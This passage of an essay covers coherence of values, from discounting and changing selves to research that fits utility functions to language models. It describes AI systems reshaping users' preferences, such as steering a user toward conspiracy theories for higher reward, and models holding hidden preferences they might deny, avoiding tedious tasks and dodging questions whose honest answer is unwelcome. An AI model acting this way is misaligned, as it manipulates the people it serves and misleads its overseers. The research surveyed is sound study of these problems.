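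Peter de Blanc called this kind of problem an "ontological crisis" in a 2011 paper about artificial agents. An agent may have a goal defined in terms of one model of the world, then replace that model with a better one in which the goal is no longer well defined. De Blanc explored ways to match states that behave similarly in the two models, so the agent could transfer its utilities from the old model to the new one. If Rosa could previously observe only whether bats flew out of the church at dusk, both outcomes with one surviving species would match "the bats survive" and get a utility of 1. That would be a mistake if she valued the variety of wildlife in her village.

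Rosa could instead keep a set of utility functions that agree with her old one about the best and worst outcomes. If losing one species falls between those two in every function, she prefers saving both species to saving one, and saving one to saving neither. But she has a preferential gap between saving one species for certain and a 50% chance of saving both. The set accurately represents what her old values imply, but it won't help her if she has to choose between those two options.

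Wentworth has raised the related problem that people value things in their own models of the world. Rosa cares about bats, and a film of bats projected onto the church wall wouldn't give her what she wants, even if it fooled her. To help her, an AI would have to find whatever in its own model corresponds to "bats" in hers. Armstrong's method of interpreting mental symbols also requires this.

Sometimes an outcome that a person values has no counterpart in an accurate model of the world. If Rosa's grandmother wants her ancestors' spirits to be at peace, and there are no spirits, no outcome in such a model would literally satisfy her. She might be content for her family to remember the ancestors and tend their graves, or she might decide that her wish no longer makes sense. Her old preferences could be perfectly coherent and still not determine which conclusion she would reach.

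## Coherence when preferences change

Rosa's grandmother might give up her wish because she learned that there are no spirits. People also change what they want without discovering that they were wrong. The axioms of expected utility theory allow this, since they apply only to a person's preferences at a single moment. A stricter definition of coherence would also require a person's preferences at different moments to fit together.

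The usual condition for coherence when preferences change is *dynamic consistency*, also known as time consistency. If a plan is best by a person's preferences when she makes it, and nothing unexpected happens, it must still be best by her preferences at each later point when she could abandon it.

### Discounting

Hana's employer offers her a bonus of either £100 in week 10 or £150 in week 12. She values money less the longer she has to wait, so she multiplies a sum due in *t* weeks by a discount factor D(*t*). *Hyperbolic* discounting uses D(*t*) = 1/(1 + *kt*). *Exponential* discounting uses D(*t*) = γ^*t*, which discounts every week at the same rate. The table uses *k* = 0.5 and γ = 0.9.

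| Discounting | When she judges | Value of £100 in week 10 | Value of £150 in week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | Week 0 | 100/6 = 16.7 | 150/7 = 21.4 |
| Hyperbolic | Week 10 | 100 | 150/2 = 75 |
| Exponential | Week 0 | 34.9 | 42.4 |
| Exponential | Week 10 | 100 | 121.5 |

If Hana discounts hyperbolically, she plans to wait for the £150 but then takes the £100. If she discounts exponentially, the £150 is worth 21.5% more to her than the £100 on both dates. A constant rate makes her consistent but not necessarily patient, since with γ = 0.8 she would prefer the £100 on both dates.

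Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that when discounting depends only on the length of the wait, a constant discount rate is both necessary and sufficient for consistency. In week 0, Hana weighs week 12 against week 10 by the ratio of their discount factors, D(12)/D(10). In week 10, she weighs the same two weeks by D(2)/D(0). These ratios agree for every pair of dates only if each extra week multiplies the discount factor by the same number. Caring about a particular date does not cause inconsistency, however, since someone who especially wants champagne on her birthday can want it just as much a year ahead as a day ahead.

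In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, the economist Tjalling Koopmans (1960) used axioms to study discounting in consumption programmes that go on for ever. The central axiom is *stationarity* (written out in HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*). If two programmes are identical in their first year, stationarity requires a person to rank them the same way after deleting that year and moving everything else a year earlier. When the utility of a programme is a weighted sum over years, stationarity means the weights must shrink by a constant factor each year. Koopmans showed that stationarity, together with continuity and a few other simple postulates, implies a preference for having good things sooner, at least for broad classes of programmes.

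Stationarity is a condition on what a person prefers at one moment, so it guarantees time consistency only when combined with *time invariance*, which means that her preferences depend on how far away outcomes are and not on today's date. Halevy (2015) showed in *Time Consistency* that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. In experiments with smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, at least half of the participants were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the time-inconsistent participants had stationary preferences. Their reversals must have happened because their preferences changed between one date and the next, so hyperbolic discounting can't be the main explanation for everyone.

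An agent that discounts hyperbolically can also keep to its plans if it always measures delays from the same starting date. In week 10, Hana would still weigh the bonuses by 1/6 and 1/7, and would wait. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) trains AI agents with general discount functions by making their policies depend on how much time has passed.

Hana's hyperbolic preferences are coherent when judged at a single moment. *Function-coherent gambles* (2025), which extends the theory of desirable gambles, proves that hyperbolic discounting satisfies its coherence axioms. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz goes further and finds no intuitive appeal in stationarity, since a person can have good reasons to want wine on one day and not another without disagreeing with her future self.

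It is hard to measure how far someone departs from discounting at a constant rate. Let *f*(*t*) be the sum due in *t* weeks that Hana likes as much as £1 today. For her, *f*(2) = £2, *f*(10) = £6 and *f*(12) = £7. Under a constant rate, *f*(12) would be 2 × 6 = £12, so her error is £5, and it grows without limit as the delays get longer. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) proves that if the error stays below some fixed bound, however large, and the discount factor falls steadily towards zero, the person's discounting is exactly exponential, so this measure cannot class anyone as slightly hyperbolic. *Exponential Discounting under Partial Efficiency* (2025) offers a less strict index for records of purchases, which separates violations of the Generalized Axiom from violations of time consistency.

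### Acting on a change that one foresees

Suppose Hana discounts hyperbolically, and in week 0 her employer offers to lock in the later bonus for a £10 fee. Her decision tree has two branches.

- *Lock it in*: she gets £140 in week 12, which is worth 20 to her in week 0.
- *Leave it open*: in week 10 she chooses again, between £100 at once (worth 16.7 to her in week 0) and £150 in week 12 (worth 21.4).

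A *naive* Hana picks the path she likes best. She leaves the choice open, intending to wait, and in week 10 she takes the £100, the worst result by her original preferences. A *sophisticated* Hana works backwards, sees that she would not wait, and pays the fee. A *resolute* Hana leaves the choice open, sticks to her plan and gets the full £150.

Strotz called the sophisticated response "precommitment", and gave savings clubs with poor returns as an example. A sophisticated person who cannot precommit has to choose the best plan among those she will actually carry out.

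Resoluteness gets Hana the most money but, like Sam's plan to turn down the certain million, it requires her to act against her preference at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that resolute choice differs from sophisticated choice only under conditions that Ulysses doesn't meet. He has himself tied to the mast because the sirens' song will change what he wants, whereas Sam's preferences stayed the same throughout.

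The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Michael Bratman's defence of resoluteness, which relies on how a person will see things at the end of her plan. Hana wants to wait when she makes the plan, and she will probably regret it afterwards if she gives in. She prefers giving in only in week 10. Bratman has more recently suggested that she may be under rational pressure to change that preference in week 10, in which case she would not have to act against it.

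David Gauthier and Edward McClennen defend a stronger kind of resoluteness. They hold that a rational person follows whichever way of deliberating serves her best overall, even when it requires an act that doesn't. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay someone $1 million if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make her ill for a day. She is paid before she has to drink it. On Gauthier and McClennen's view, she should form the intention and then drink the toxin, although drinking it gains her nothing. Many philosophers find this conclusion absurd. Bratman's appeal to regret is more convincing, but it works only when the change of preference is temporary.

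### Changes that are not mistakes

In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Richard Pettigrew describes trying for a long time to decide whether to adopt a child. Pettigrew's values at the time might favour staying child-free, but a parent's values might favour having adopted. Considering regret doesn't settle the choice, because someone could be glad of either decision after living with it. Religious conversion raises the same difficulty. A convert may be glad of a change that would have appalled her earlier self, even if neither has made an error of fact or logic.

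One response is to treat each temporary self, or *time-slice*, as a separate agent. Coherence then applies only within a slice, so someone who converts to another religion is no more incoherent than two neighbors of different faiths. But many of the things people care about take longer than a slice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who always intends to save for retirement but, whenever she could start, prefers one more small indulgence. Every slice can satisfy the axioms and want her to have a pension, yet she never gets one. The encyclopedia grants that a person might be too fragmented to have any lasting concerns, in which case inconsistency may be inevitable. Most people do have lasting concerns, so a definition of a person's values has to cover more than her preferences at a single moment.

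Another response is to decide by the preferences of the *present self*. This is the simplest rule to follow, since a person can only act on the preferences she has. But her later selves have to live with the results, and the rule's answer depends on when she applies it. If Pettigrew's values shifted between March and June, the rule could recommend one choice in March and a different one in June.

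Strotz suggested a partial remedy. Mr Smith in 1955 is probably as good a judge as anyone of how to divide his money between 1960 and 1970, because both dates are too far off for him to be tempted. This is sensible when the conflict comes from impatience, but it doesn't help with adoption, because deciding well in advance doesn't make a childless person's values any more like a parent's.

Pettigrew's own answer, in the 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves. According to a summary from the University of Bristol, each self has a local utility function, and the person should choose by a global utility function that is a weighted average of the local ones.

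Suppose that Mei is deciding whether to adopt, and that only the selves who would exist in each future have a say about it.

| Future | Utility for Mei now | Utility for Mei later, in that future |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 4 | 9 |
| Stay child-free | 7 | 7 |

With equal weights, adopting scores 6.5 and staying child-free scores 7. If her present self has a weight of 0.3, adopting scores higher, at 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.5. Adopting comes out ahead whenever that weight is below 0.4, and the axioms don't determine what the weight should be. Pettigrew spends much of the book on this question. Past selves make it harder, since few people think an ambition they had at twelve should count as much as one they have now.

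The main objection to averaging is that, like Armstrong's method, it needs a common scale. Halving the parent's utilities wouldn't change her preferences, but it would turn the 9 into 4.5, and adopting could then never win, whatever the weights. Strotz had already seen this problem. He called a person over time "an infinity of individuals", and economists have no agreed way to compare one individual's utility with another's.

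Averaging can also produce reversals that none of the selves would make alone. Suppose Hana gives equal weight to a patient self with a weekly discount factor of 0.9 and an impatient self with a factor of 0.5. In week 0, the average value of the £100 is 17.5 and that of the £150 is 21.2, so she prefers the £150. If she takes a fresh average in week 10, the values are 100 and 79.5, so she switches to the £100, although both selves discount at a constant rate. She can avoid this by keeping the weights she set in week 0. Millner and Heal (2018) point out that some economists' definitions of time consistency rule out this solution because they include time invariance, which consistency doesn't require.

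### Systems that change the preferences they serve

The preference changes discussed so far come from the passage of time or a person's own decisions, but another person or a machine can also cause them. A common test for a nudge is whether the person it steers approves of it afterwards. Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's objection that if the nudge changes her values, she may approve of it only because of that change.

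Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The standard model of an AI agent has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function that scores each step. They add a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects her judgements. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ.

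In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now scores being shown them at −100, but would score it at 100 once he believed. If the system adds up Bob's judgements as he makes them, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than leaving him alone would score. No policy is best under both of Bob's reward functions, a situation they call *normative ambiguity*.

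They compare eight objectives a system could have, of which these five show the range.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Favours turning her into someone easier to please |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in her first preferences |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to the change |
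| Privileged reward | One chosen version of her | Someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | May permit only inaction |

Real-time reward resembles the time-slice view, and initial reward gives priority to the preferences a person has when the system starts. A system that optimises initial reward can still change a person in ways she later judges to be worse. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit in which Derek wants to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that optimises his initial reward will push him into becoming a poet and keep him there, although he then scores every step at −10. Privileged reward includes proposals such as Yudkowsky's, which gives priority to the preferences the person would have after idealised reflection.

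Their own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reachable reward function. Among the policies that pass, it rejects any policy if another passing policy scores higher under one reward function and no lower under the rest. This is the unanimity rule of the multi-utility representation, applied to the reward functions a person could come to have. ParetoUD needs no weights, but in Bob's case only inaction passes.

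Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows every reward function and how its actions change θ, and that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning. They argue that the first assumption strengthens their conclusion, because even complete knowledge doesn't settle which judgements should count. They also observe that the same numbers can describe influence that seems desirable. If the system were a piano teacher and Bob a pupil who hated practising at first, many people would want the teacher to persist, so the mathematics alone isn't enough to tell corruption from education.

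Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, respond by limiting how a system may change someone. They divide a person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Their *inner coherence* constraint limits disagreement between these layers over time. Let D(θₜ, *s*ₜ) be the disagreement between layers at time *t*, given the person's situation *s*ₜ. The system may follow a policy only if the sum of γ^*t* × D(θₜ, *s*ₜ) over the whole period is at most a tolerance ε, where γ is at most 1 and values below 1 give later disagreement less weight.

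One measure they suggest for D compares rankings. Suppose Hana can spend, save or give away her bonus, and a budgeting app counts the pairs of options that her wants and her values rank in opposite orders. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 5, three approaches compare as follows.

| What the app does | Disagreement in weeks 0, 1 and 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sets a strict budget that she gradually comes to like | 3, 1, 0 | 3.9 |
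| Leaves her mildly torn each week | 2, 2, 2 | 5.42 |
| Persuades her that thrift and generosity are pointless | 2, 0, 0 | 2 |

The constraint allows the strict budget, which is difficult in the first week but soon proves worthwhile, and forbids the lasting conflict. But the app that talks Hana out of her values scores highest, because inner coherence measures whether the layers agree, regardless of which layer changed.

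Kanwal and Tran have other constraints that could rule this out, which they call meta-preferences, using the term more broadly than Armstrong does. One requires that the person not be too dissatisfied with what happened when she judges it by her final preferences. The app would probably satisfy this, since Hana has no complaint once she is persuaded. The final-reward objective has the same weakness. Another constraint forbids the system to make the person's factual beliefs less accurate, which would help only if the app misled Hana. The constraint best suited to the case is *bounded influence*, which limits how far and how fast her preferences may move away from where they would have gone under some baseline policy.

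That constraint depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works for preventing manipulation but not for cases such as addiction, where the person's existing course is the problem. They also leave open how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure disagreement and how much of it to tolerate. Their formula can enforce a judgement about which changes are acceptable, but someone has to make that judgement first. Two people who disagreed about Hana's thrift could set different limits and each call the result coherent.

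## Whether a good utility fit shows that values are present: tests on language models

If a definition of value coherence consists only of formal tests, something without values might pass them all. Language models are the best available test case for this problem because researchers can give a model thousands of comparisons with little effort, repeat a question word for word, and sometimes inspect the calculations behind an answer.

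Studies of language models test several properties, and some of their disagreements come from treating one as evidence of another. A utility function *fits* a model's choices if it reproduces them, including comparisons researchers held back when estimating it. It *generalises* if it also accounts for choices about new outcomes. The preferences it describes *influence action* if they affect what the model does when it isn't asked to compare outcomes.

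### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times. They put the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

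They then fitted a random utility model in which each outcome has its own average utility, μ, and its own variance, σ². If the variation is normal and independent, the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below a number. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the chance is Φ(1), or about 84%.

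More capable models fitted this description better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle. Their utilities for lotteries also came closer to the average utility of the prizes, as expected utility theory requires, and a simple formula could predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity. Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny any such preference if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

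*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, June 2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models. The outcomes were government policies and numbers of lives saved, either among people of different religions or nationalities or among animals of different species. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-back comparisons on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and outcome type.

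The way a language model produces text guarantees part of any such fit. The model gives a score to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and turns the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this rule is a random utility model, with the scores as utilities. Within a single question, every language model therefore maximises a noisy utility function, even if it is producing nonsense. Evidence of values has to come from the same utilities recurring across many questions. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the fitted model describes them all with 1,000 numbers, so its success shows that the answers aren't haphazard.

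### When the answer depends on which option comes first

In close comparisons, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", regardless of which outcome had that letter. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow a tie. They average the answers from both orders, which turns "always A" into a 50% chance for each outcome. They found that this greatly improved predictions of choices not used to fit the utility model.

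Other researchers treat the same behaviour as a fault. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a violation of completeness, along with any answer that two options are incomparable. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) counts it towards preference cycles.

The way a researcher handles the order of options can change whether a model's preferences appear coherent. Suppose a model always picks whichever option is listed first, and a researcher asks once about each pair of A, B and C, putting the options in random order. The answers can form eight equally likely patterns, two of which are cycles, so the model appears to have cyclic preferences a quarter of the time. If the researcher instead averages over both orders, the model appears indifferent between all three, and a utility function fits the averaged answers exactly.

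Position bias affects the claim that coherence grows with capability. Wang and colleagues tested 20 models, asking each to choose which of two questions to answer. More capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Without the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. In a similar experiment with professional tasks, leaving out such models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for a measure of how consistently models choose, but a habit of picking the first option is weak evidence that a model's values conflict.

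Forced choices also can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap like Noor's. Mazeika and colleagues measure completeness by how decisively a model chooses, but a model could be indecisive for either reason.

### One ordering, several or none

Even when a model's answers vary, we can test whether they fit a single ordering with random noise. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If each option has one stable utility and the noise is the same for all of them, A's utility lead over C is the sum of its lead over B and B's lead over C, so the model should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. The general condition, called *strong stochastic transitivity*, is that if a model chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it must choose A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates.

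A researcher might set a weaker condition, requiring only that the majority choices form an ordering, or that the individual choices could have come from a different ordering each time, as Tom's did when his ranking changed from day to day. The table compares the three conditions.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority choices form an ordering | Strong stochastic transitivity | Some mixture of orderings fits |
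|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 80% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Yes | No | No |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | No | No | Yes |

No mixture fits the third row because every ordering in the mixture would have to put A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, September 2026) tested strong stochastic transitivity on seven models. Two tasks were judgements about which joke was funnier and which person a runaway car should sacrifice, and two were factual questions about which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each of the four tasks had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in four wordings and both orders.

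For nearly every model and task, the violations were larger than a single ordering with noise would produce. They persisted when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues say that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but this is only true if the noise is the same for every option. Mazeika's model lets the variance differ. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0 and −0.5, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. By Mazeika's formula, A is chosen over B 84% of the time and B over C 57% of the time, but A is chosen over C only 69% of the time, when strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 84%. A mild violation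 could therefore come from one ordering in which some options are noisier than others. A cycle like GPT-OSS 20B's could not come from such an ordering, because in Mazeika's model the option with the higher average is always chosen more than half the time.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model draws on several orderings, perhaps because it learned from the writing of millions of people with incompatible values. They fitted a mixture of up to five orderings, each with its own noise, and tested it on held-out pairs. The mixture usually predicted at least as well as a single ordering, and its advantage was largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

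The success on half-lives complicates this explanation, since answering a factual question doesn't require values. In the city task, one model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, placed Denver third in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, and forty-first in its main one. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to confusion about particular cities. Several orderings can therefore reflect mistakes instead of competing values. A single ordering doesn't prove that a model holds a value either. One ordering was enough to describe how Gemma 4 31B compared cities, but this doesn't mean that the model values large populations.

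In November 2026, Wasson, Song and colleagues reached a different result in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for others' physical safety, which made 21 pairs. The researchers repeated these pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, producing 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in total. They read the chance of each answer directly from the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer, rather than estimating it from repeated answers.

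In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices formed a single ordering. The model followed that ordering at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8 of those sets, 6 of which came from GPT-5.2. A mixture of orderings fitted only 13 sets. Reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking or the pattern of failures in 26 of 30 cases.

These results conflict with the idea of several orderings more than they first seem to. Chawla's mixture is a special case of the mixtures that Wasson and colleagues tested, so any set that fails their test doesn't fit Chawla's model either. Both results can hold, because a mixture can predict better than a single ordering and still be false. The studies also used different models and questions, and Chawla's mixture ignores the order in which the options appeared.

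Averaging a model's results can create order that the separate results lack. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the averages for four of the five models gave a single ordering that a mixture also fitted. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, much as people do. Yet none of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 12 separate sets had fitted any mixture. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the model's separate sets. A researcher who saw only the averages would have concluded that these models had a stable moral hierarchy.

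The models in this study had to answer without reasoning first, so the results don't show what they would choose after deliberation. Other studies suggest that deliberation matters.

### Changing the outcomes

Held-out comparisons test whether a utility function can predict a language model's choices in new pairings of the same outcomes. A harder test changes the outcomes. If a model prefers a country with a free press to an unrelated outcome, it should still prefer that country when the law protects the press more strongly.

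In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built 100 "ladders" on this principle. They started from outcomes in Mazeika's list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. Another AI model checked that the steps were in a sensible order. They then had 16 configurations of various models choose between every step and 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose the ladder statement at least as often at each step as at the step below it.

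On average, only 59.5% of these seven-step series never fell, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. The same models chose the better of two steps 97.3% of the time in direct comparisons. So a model could choose step five over step four, yet choose step four more often than step five when each was compared with the same third statement.

The score is strict because a single fall in six moves fails the whole series. If falls were independent, a fall rate of about 8% per move would produce the average score. Most series also had a clear trend, and a curve that moved in only one direction accounted for about 93% of the variation in a series on average. Ajayi and colleagues accept that the models respond to the strength of an outcome, but argue that this response doesn't produce a consistent ranking.

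The score can also be too lenient. A model that rejected the ladder statement at every step would score 100%, since its series would never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but its choices changed unusually little from step to step, so some of its apparent coherence may be insensitivity to the differences between steps.

Ajayi and colleagues also found no steady improvement with model size. The table shows the share of series that never fell for each of three sizes of GPT-5.4.

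| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning raised the scores of all three models, and the smallest with reasoning beat the largest without it. But reasoning lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

Tak and colleagues found in January 2026 that reasoning also made models comply better with the four axioms of expected utility theory. To test continuity, for example, they offered models a choice between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A consistent model should switch from the certain sum to the gamble only once. But in the tests of continuity and independence, they told the models to maximise money. A high score on those two tests shows that a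 model can apply an objective it was given, but doesn't show that it has one of its own.

### From answers to actions

Most of these questions have no consequences. When Tak and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3 8B, whether it preferred $20 or $30, its written reasoning alternated between "Indifferent", because an AI can't receive money, and the larger sum, because the user probably expected that answer. It then chose the $30. This answer fits a utility function for money, but the reasoning gives no sign that the model valued money.

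Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing action by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is well below the accuracy of the best fits. The test also still measured the models' answers rather than their actions.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model works harder for outcomes that its fitted utilities rank higher. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt presented the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other AI models then judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome each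 entry was written for.

| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first entry | Clear effects in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Urged to do well or not | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| Told it is "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The 28 cases combine seven models with four tasks. The other comparisons show that the models could produce better work and that the judges could detect it, so the null result for preferred outcomes is much more informative.

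The models wrote no better when winning would bring about an outcome they preferred than when no outcome was promised. This weakens one defence of fitted utilities, that a conscientious person would write equally good essays to save ten lives or a hundred. A defender could more plausibly reply that the models may have treated the sponsor as fictional, but some outcomes did affect their work. When winning would fund something harmful, judges preferred the models' entries to entries written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

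Models' preferences seem to affect which task they do more than how well they do it. Wang and colleagues required models to carry out whatever they chose. When offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models usually chose the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as sorting words, than for creative work of similar length, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Zhou and Ackerman cite similar findings by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on performance. Some evidence suggests that preferences also affect effort. In *Value Leakage* (2026), how long models persisted with a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive it.

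These results most plausibly show that capable models have real but narrow preferences, which guide some choices between tasks but don't work as general goals. The evidence for several orderings is weaker, because they also appear in factual questions and rarely fit moral choices exactly. Question format explains much of the apparent moral hierarchy in Wasson's averages, but not the models' aversion to tedious work, since Wang and colleagues randomized the order of the options.

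A model's preferences may also belong to a character it is playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple formula that predicts two models' choices of task from their internal activity, but warns that the preferences may be those of the persona a model adopts. In Tak's experiments, telling a model to act afraid made it refuse almost every gamble. Finding a utility inside a model therefore doesn't show whether the preference belongs to the model or to a persona.

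### Fit, generalisation and action in people

These distinctions apply to people too. A good fit to someone's preferences among old options doesn't determine what they will prefer among new ones, as in the example of Ines, Tomas and the beef stew.

A ranking can also generalise without guiding action. Suppose Omar says he would rather spend an evening playing with his children than watch television. His answers stay consistent when a researcher varies the games, the programmes and the length of the evening, but he watches television every night. He might have the preference but be weak-willed, or he might just know what a good father would say. To tell which, we would have to look for other effects of the preference, such as guilt or an attempt to get rid of the television. A definition of values should require some effect beyond the answers, to rule out recited ones, but it shouldn't require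 people to act on their values every time, because weak-willed people have values too.

Values can also guide action without producing a good utility fit. Noor practises the violin for hours and volunteers at a hospital, so both music and service guide what she does, but no single utility function represents her preferences between careers.
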